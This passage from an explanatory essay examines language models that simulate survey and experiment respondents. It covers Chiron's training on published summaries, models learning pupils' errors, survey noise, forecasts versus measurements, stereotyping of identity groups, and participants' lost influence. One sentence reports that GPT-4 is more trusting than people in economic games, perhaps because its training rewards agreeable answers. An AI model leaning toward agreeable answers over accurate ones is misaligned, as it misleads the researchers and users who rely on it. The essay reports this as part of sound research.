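Most of the relationships between traits are close to the human ones, but open-mindedness and grit are linked far more strongly in the simulated respondents than in people, who hardly show the link. This would have misled a researcher looking for new links between traits. The method also requires the human correlations between traits in advance, so it can extend a well-studied set of traits to new items but can't show how the traits in a new set are related.

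### Respondents built from published results

Psychological experiments are rarely published with every participant's answers. Articles usually report the average and standard deviation in each condition and the size of the effect. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) used these summaries to build training data for a model called Chiron.

One method starts with answers from a range of language models to the materials of 63 published experiments. For each experiment, it selects as many simulated participants as there were people in the original study, then edits as few answers as possible until the averages, spread and effects match the published ones. In training, all the participants in one condition share the same prompt but have different answers, so the model can reduce its loss only by giving each answer a probability that matches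 how often it occurs.

Spread is particularly important in experiments because psychologists measure effects relative to it. Cohen's d is the difference between the averages of two conditions divided by the standard deviation within them. If a treatment raises the average rating by half a point and people's ratings have a standard deviation of 1, d is 0.5, a medium effect. If a model's averages are exactly right but its standard deviation is 0.25, d is 2, a very large effect.

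Ye and colleagues tested Chiron on 15 further studies, with 45 conditions, that it had not been trained on. They compared it with GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and the Qwen model that Chiron is based on. Chiron's error in the distribution of answers was 0.0755, compared with 0.1248 to 0.1638 for the others. Its average error in Cohen's d was 0.224, compared with 0.798 for the Qwen model and 1.254 to 3.895 for the three frontier models. In one study, each of these three models gave no variation within a pair of conditions.

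The stronger models therefore distorted the experiments more than the weaker one did. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the training that turns models into helpful assistants, which is consistent with the effect of reward training on a 60/40 split. But the models also differ in developer, size and training data, so this comparison can't isolate the cause.

Chiron was less successful at predicting which results would be statistically significant, on a score that gives no credit for correctly predicting no effect. Across 53 tests, it correctly predicted 20 significant effects and 14 null results. Each of the other models correctly predicted 29 to 31 significant effects but only 2 to 5 null results. In total, Chiron was right 34 times and the others 31 to 36 times. A model that predicts an effect almost everywhere does well when most published effects are real, but it is little help in deciding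 which experiments are worth running.

Matching the summaries does not ensure that each simulated participant's answers fit together as a person's would. Because the researchers changed as few answers as possible, the training data may still contain some of the unrealistic combinations that the original language models produced. The tests on the 15 studies cover averages, spread and effects, but not correlations between items.

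The researchers also trained Chiron on individuals' questionnaire answers and writings, and with this data they tested new people and new subject areas separately. Given some of a person's answers or writings, Chiron predicted the rest correctly 52% of the time for new people in the 25 areas it had trained on, compared with 39% to 43% for the other models. In four areas it had not trained on, including vocational interests, it was correct 39% of the time, compared with 31% to 37% for the others. Most of its advantage therefore depended on having trained on the same kind of question.

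### What learning mistakes does to a model

A model that learns to answer as people do may get worse at other tasks. Sonkar, Liu and Baraniuk (2024), in *Student Data Paradox and Curious Case of Single Student-Tutor Model*, trained models on 648 conversations between a tutor and a student about college biology. One version learned to write the student's turns, mistakes included, and a control version learned to write the tutor's. The table gives the percentage scores of a 7-billion-parameter model called Vicuna on three standard tests:

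| | ARC (science reasoning) | TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.2 | 50.3 | 51.0 |
| Trained on the tutor's turns | 52.1 | 52.3 | 51.3 |
| Trained on the student's turns | 40.6 | 36.9 | 50.8 |
| The same, with markers | 45.5 | 44.8 | 51.5 |

Training on the student's turns lowered two of the scores by about 13 points, but training on the tutor's turns did not cause this drop. The general knowledge score stayed the same, so the model had not simply lost knowledge. It may have kept answering like a student when not asked to. The last row supports this explanation, because adding a marker at the beginning and end of every student turn, with no other change, recovered part of the loss.

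Lower scores matter to a company that wants one model both to understand pupils' errors and to teach, but not much to a publisher who uses the model only as a simulated class. But the simulation would also be less accurate if the errors spread to problems that don't require the missing skill, because a pupil who can't multiply out brackets should still solve equations without brackets.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, studied this using computer-generated algebra problems with correct and incorrect step-by-step solutions. In one typical error, a pupil multiplies only the last term in the brackets, so that 3(2x + 4) becomes 2x + 12. Models with 4 to 8 billion parameters learned such an error from a few hundred or a few thousand examples, but then also failed on types of problem where it did not apply. Mixing in correct solutions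 fixed this. For most errors, one correct example for every four faulty ones was enough for the model to make the error where it applied and solve the other problems.

After training on ten misconceptions together, a model's accuracy on ordinary problems rose from 93% to 98%, even without extra correct examples. This may be because training on several errors at once makes them easier to distinguish from the correct method. The single model learned all ten misconceptions, including four incompatible ways of finishing ax = b, which give x as a + b, b, a − b and a/b. This weakens an argument by Sonkar and colleagues, who assumed that one model would struggle to represent contradictory rules and concluded that simulating varied pupils could take many separate models.

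Training a model on people's answers can have side effects even when it doesn't teach the model their mistakes. Jo's model learned opinions, which are neither right nor wrong, and afterwards did worse on almost all of the 15 MMLU subjects shown. The version trained on *Family Feud* answers did better on them, but it told jokes without a punchline and broke off about a third of its stories early. Jo suggests that training the model on the letters of survey options interfered with its answers to exam questions that used the same letters. Nobody has tested that explanation. A developer who trains a model on survey data should check its other abilities before using it for anything else.

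The algebra experiments also point to a problem with most existing data. When Liu and colleagues trained the models only on wrong final answers, without the steps, the models reproduced the intended error less than 30% of the time, regardless of the number of training examples. School tests and platforms such as Eedi mostly record which option a pupil chose, not the steps the pupil took. This may partly explain why training on Eedi answers did no better than prompting in 2024.

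Even with the steps, 80 examples of each misconception were too few for nine of the ten, and rare misconceptions may not occur 80 times in a whole school. *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (2025) describes one way around this shortage. Its method generates faulty reasoning without any examples of human errors, and keeps only the cases in which the misconception and the wrong answer match. Such data can teach a model what an error looks like, but a publisher would still need real pupils' answers to learn how common each error is.

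## When a model should reproduce a population's answers

Whether a model should reproduce a population's answers depends on why people's answers differ and on how someone will use the model's answers. For example, a publisher may want a model that makes pupils' mistakes, but a company that sells homework help does not.

### Knowledge, values and noise

People answer the same question differently because they have different knowledge or values, or because of noise such as slips, guesses and careless clicks.

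Suppose a pupil adds 1/2 and 1/3 by adding the numerators and adding the denominators, and writes 2/5, while a classmate writes 5/6. The two differ in what they know, and the first pupil is wrong. She would probably change her answer if someone pointed out that 2/5 is less than the 1/2 she started with.

Suppose a woman asks ten friends whether she should take a job abroad or stay to look after her father, and they split five to five. They differ in values, and they might still disagree after hearing each other's reasons.

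Finally, someone who fills in surveys for money clicks "agree" without reading the statement. Tomorrow the same person might click "disagree".

| | Same answer if asked again? | Same answer after hearing the reasons? | What an assistant should do | What a simulated population should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fraction | Usually | Usually not | Give the correct answer | Make the mistake as often as pupils do |
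| Split dilemma | Usually | Often | Explain both sides | Split as people do |
| Careless click | Only by chance | Does not apply | Ignore it | Leave it out of estimates of opinion |

Real answers often mix the three. Some of the friends may say "stay" only because they think the father is more ill than he is, which is a difference in knowledge. Noise is sometimes useful to reproduce. Lucky guesses raise the real pass rate of a multiple-choice item, so a simulated class should make them too. A survey company also needs simulated careless answers to test the checks it uses to catch them.

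Careless clicks distort estimates of rare opinions most. If 2% of people hold an opinion and 5% of respondents click yes or no at random, the survey's expected result is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 50% = 4.4%, more than double the true figure. A model that matched this 4.4% would score better on agreement with the survey than one that gave the true 2%. *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (Keeter, 2024) describes a poll of self-selected volunteers that may have misled the public about Holocaust denial among young Americans. Removing bogus respondents usually improves such polls, but *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports that no single method does so reliably.

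### Four premises

The argument for letting a model reproduce a population's answers has four premises:

1. Some uses need what people would say, not what is best.
2. The measured agreement is good enough for the use in question.
3. The model can keep simulation apart from advice.
4. The simulation does not harm the people it represents.

Each use needs its own argument, because a model good enough for testing a draft questionnaire may not be good enough for replacing the survey.

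### Forecasts and measurements

The exam publisher is a clear case for the first premise, because the answer key doesn't show which wrong option will attract children. But a critic can object that a model's output isn't what people say. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), ask whether AI-generated answers count as public opinion, since a survey observes what people express and a model only approximates what they might say. AAPOR's *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) does not count such answers as coming from "participants", and tells researchers not to call AI-generated data a "poll" or a "survey".

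Recht (2026) distinguishes forecasts from measurements in *Frontiers in Making up People*. The distinction partly answers this objection, although Recht is still baffled by the enthusiasm for simulated respondents. A forecast predicts a result that does not exist yet, such as the number of votes a candidate will get. A measurement estimates something that exists now, such as the share of voters who support the candidate today. Nobody has to talk to voters to forecast an election. The publisher needs a forecast of the pass rate, which a trial with real children can later check. A government that wants to know what citizens think of a new tax needs a measurement, so it should ask the citizens.

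### Good enough for a pilot

Even where a forecast is enough, it has to be accurate. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares predictions of the gap between the two parties in 14 races. The typical error (RMSE) was 8.3 points for synthetic data and 6.4 for same-day averages of real polls. Fourteen races are too few to show how large the difference is, and Verasight has a commercial interest in the result because it sells surveys of people.

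A larger simulated sample would not necessarily have helped. Suppose 50% of people support a policy but 55% of a model's simulated respondents do. With 1,000 respondents, the usual margin of error is about 3 points. With 100,000 it is 0.3 points, but the estimate is still 5 points too high. The poll aggregator and election forecaster 50+1 does not collect synthetic polls, because their errors lack the structure that makes averaging real polls work.

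Asking a model the same questions again doesn't help much either. Bang and colleagues ran the same questions twice through each of four leading models, and the errors in the two runs had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96. Averaging the two runs improved on the better run by only 1% to 3%. If the errors had been independent and equally large, averaging would have halved the squared error.

Defenders reply that some uses can tolerate these errors. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, recommend simulations for pilot studies and exploratory research, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false positives. They think the remaining problems, including the lack of variety, can be solved.

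Their best evidence is a 2024 test by Hewitt and colleagues on 70 survey experiments in the United States. After adjustment for sampling error, GPT-4's predictions correlated at 0.91 with the average treatment effects, compared with 0.84 for laypeople's. For unpublished studies, which could not have been in the training data, the correlation was 0.94. Anthis and colleagues describe the 0.91 as 91% of the variation, but it corresponds to about 83%. GPT-4 was much worse at predicting field experiments and differences in effect between demographic groups. Hewitt and colleagues did not report its accuracy on the results that people found hard to predict, from which a researcher would learn the most.

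Many critics accept simulation for pilot studies too. Researchers at Prolific, an online survey platform, tried to reproduce the answers of 996 Americans. They gave models either no personal information, only demographics, or demographics and interview transcripts. According to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*, they concluded that simulation is suitable for exploratory research but not for measurement. Prolific has a commercial interest in human respondents, but some people who build simulations make a similar distinction. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026), which is about generating survey answers, warns against replacing human surveys in consequential decisions.

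Rothschild and colleagues rank three uses of models in surveys by risk. The safest is to have a model fill in a draft questionnaire many times to find ambiguous wording or questions that lead to the wrong next question. Filling gaps in human data is riskier, especially for groups with few or no real respondents. Replacing all the respondents is riskiest. They also suspect that models are least accurate for the people who cost the most to reach, for whom simulation would save the most money.

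A human trial after the pilot catches only some of the pilot's errors. Suppose a publisher has 100 draft items and gives children only the 40 that did best in simulation. The trial will expose bad items among those 40, but it won't identify good items among the 60 rejected. The publisher could estimate how many good items it rejected by adding ten randomly chosen rejected items to the trial.

Some researchers use models for more than pilots. They first show that a model agrees with people on past studies, then use it in place of people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) calls this approach "validate-then-simulate". Rothschild and colleagues warn against assuming that good performance on one task will carry over to other tasks or to the future. Companies can also change a model without telling its users, so the earlier agreement may no longer hold.

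### Keeping advice apart from simulation

Suppose 30% of pupils write 2/5 for the sum of 1/2 and 1/3. If a homework assistant sampled its answers from the pupils' answers, 3,000 of every 10,000 pupils who asked would get an answer that the developer knows is wrong. Always giving the most common answer would avoid this error, but the most common answer can also be wrong, as it was among candidates on 147 questions in Spain's specialist exams.

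Explaining both sides, as an Overton-pluralistic model does, would help the woman with the job offer more than either method. If 60% of people would stay, an assistant that always gives the majority's answer hides a view that 40% of people hold, perhaps for good reasons. Sampling would give that view to 40% of users, but nobody would hear both sides, and her advice would depend on luck. She has to decide by her own values, and she can't learn those from the population's split.

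A simulation should therefore reproduce mistakes and disagreements that an assistant should handle differently, and one model may not be able to do both. Training on students' errors can make a model's ordinary answers worse, and training a model to be a good assistant can make it a worse simulator. For example, Anthis and colleagues say that a model trained to avoid gender stereotypes might simulate too many women among Fortune 500 executives, about 90% of whom were men in 2024. They also report that GPT-4 is more trusting than people in some economic games, perhaps because its training rewards agreeable answers.

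One solution, suggested by Anthis and colleagues, is to have the model predict people's answers as an expert would, rather than play a person. A model can truthfully say "About 30% of pupils will write 2/5" without presenting 2/5 as the correct sum. A developer who needs rows of simulated answers, which a forecast doesn't provide, could use a separate model that never gives advice to the public. Readers also need to be able to tell AI-generated answers from human ones, and AAPOR's code requires researchers to identify AI-generated cases in a study of public opinion.

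### Stereotypes and sameness

The fourth premise is the most disputed. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson argue that simulation can harm the groups it represents even when its purpose is harmless (*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, 2024). They compared free-text answers from 3,200 people with answers from four 2023 models playing members of 16 groups, defined by race, gender, age or disability.

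Some people wrote as members of their own group and others imitated a group they did not belong to, so the researchers could test whether a model sounded more like a group's members or like outsiders. They made 24 comparisons for each group on the question of what life is like for its members, using six measures on each of four models. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. One model, playing a person with impaired vision, began an answer about immigration by explaining that it couldn't "visually observe the nuances" of the border.

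Wang and colleagues suggest this happens because text rarely includes information about who wrote it. When a text mentions blindness, for example, the author may well be sighted. They connect the result to a history of other people speaking for disabled people, including studies that used blindfolded sighted participants instead of blind people.

The models' answers were also less varied than people's on nearly every measure. When Wang and colleagues sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three. Simulated non-binary people often described the same difficulty, that others ignored their pronouns, while real participants disagreed about what being non-binary involves. Raising GPT-4's temperature to 1.4 made it produce nonsense, and its answers were still less varied than people's.

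Wang and colleagues blame this sameness on cross-entropy training, which they say favours the most likely answer. But that kind of training preserves the town's 60/40 split, so reward training is a more likely cause in chatbots. Miklian, Hoelscher and Katsos (2026) found the same problem in five newer models, whose simulated answers were plausible but more uniform than those in a survey of 420 Silicon Valley coders and developers.

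Some changes reduce the harm. Naming a persona Darnell Pierre, for example, instead of calling him a Black man, often brought the answers closer to those of Black men, though not for every model. If the aim is only to collect varied ideas, researchers may not need demographic labels. Random personal details gave the widest range of answers on three of the four models, and star signs and personality types did well on the fourth.

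Wang and colleagues accept that simulation may be justified for pilot studies, or where a study would distress real participants. They object most strongly to simulating answers about what it is like to belong to a group, because only members can answer from experience. Simulating a mixed class's answers to a fractions test raises this problem much less, provided the simulated pupils differ in their skills and not in their ethnicity.

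### What participants lose

Even a perfectly accurate simulation would leave real people out of the research. In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) reviewed 16 proposals to replace human participants, three of them commercial products. Their stated benefits were faster research, lower costs, more diverse data and protection for participants. Agnew and colleagues accept that better models might overcome problems such as missing minority views, but argue that replacement conflicts with the purpose of participation. A person can refuse to take part, withhold data, complain, or report an unethical study to a regulator or a newspaper. Replacing people with simulated respondents transfers these powers to the researchers or removes them.

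Anthis and colleagues reply that they have not seen anyone in the literature propose relying entirely on technology. They expect most simulation researchers to agree that AI should not completely replace people. The reply is weaker now, because Rothschild and colleagues report that some companies sell "samples" made entirely of synthetic responses. Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, describes a similar offer to political campaigns, which could test messages on simulated focus groups without speaking to a voter.

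How much participants lose depends on how much say they had. Schools in England have to take part in trials of national tests, so a pupil has little power to refuse. A simulated first round would spare some children a test. Pupils influence the result because the agency can drop a question that confuses them, but they would keep this influence if a human trial followed. Answering a survey about a new law may be the only way most respondents can influence it. Pew Research Center expects that AI may one day imitate people's answers more accurately, but still considers asking real people to be the point of polling.

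Agnew and colleagues recommend asking participants whether they want to give up their role. For example, a publisher could ask schools before replacing a round of trials. Some might be glad to, while others would miss the payment that many studies offer.

### Whose answers to reproduce

Even if all four premises hold, someone still has to choose the population. Suppose the town with the grant has 6,000 voters, 60% of whom want the library, and 4,000 other residents, mostly children, 30% of whom do. The library wins among voters, but the swimming pool wins among all 10,000 residents, because only 48% of them want the library. A model could match either population perfectly, but measuring agreement can't settle whether the children's answers should count, because that is a value judgement.

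AAPOR's code requires researchers to state the rules that define their population, including its location, age and period, so readers can see the choice and object to it. The period is easy to overlook with a language model, because its training text comes from the past. Agnew and colleagues point out that a model trained on data from before 2018 would miss the change in social media users' privacy concerns that began in March of that year.

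The most useful population to simulate may not match a real one. English learners made up 4.6% of the fourth graders in Martiniello's study, so an item's unfairness to them would hardly change its overall pass rate. A publisher that wants to predict that rate should simulate English learners in their real proportion. To find unfair items, it would do better to simulate equal numbers of English learners and other pupils, then compare pupils of equal ability across the two groups. Any stereotyping of English learners would then affect half the data, so the publisher should also include enough real English learners in the trial to check the result.
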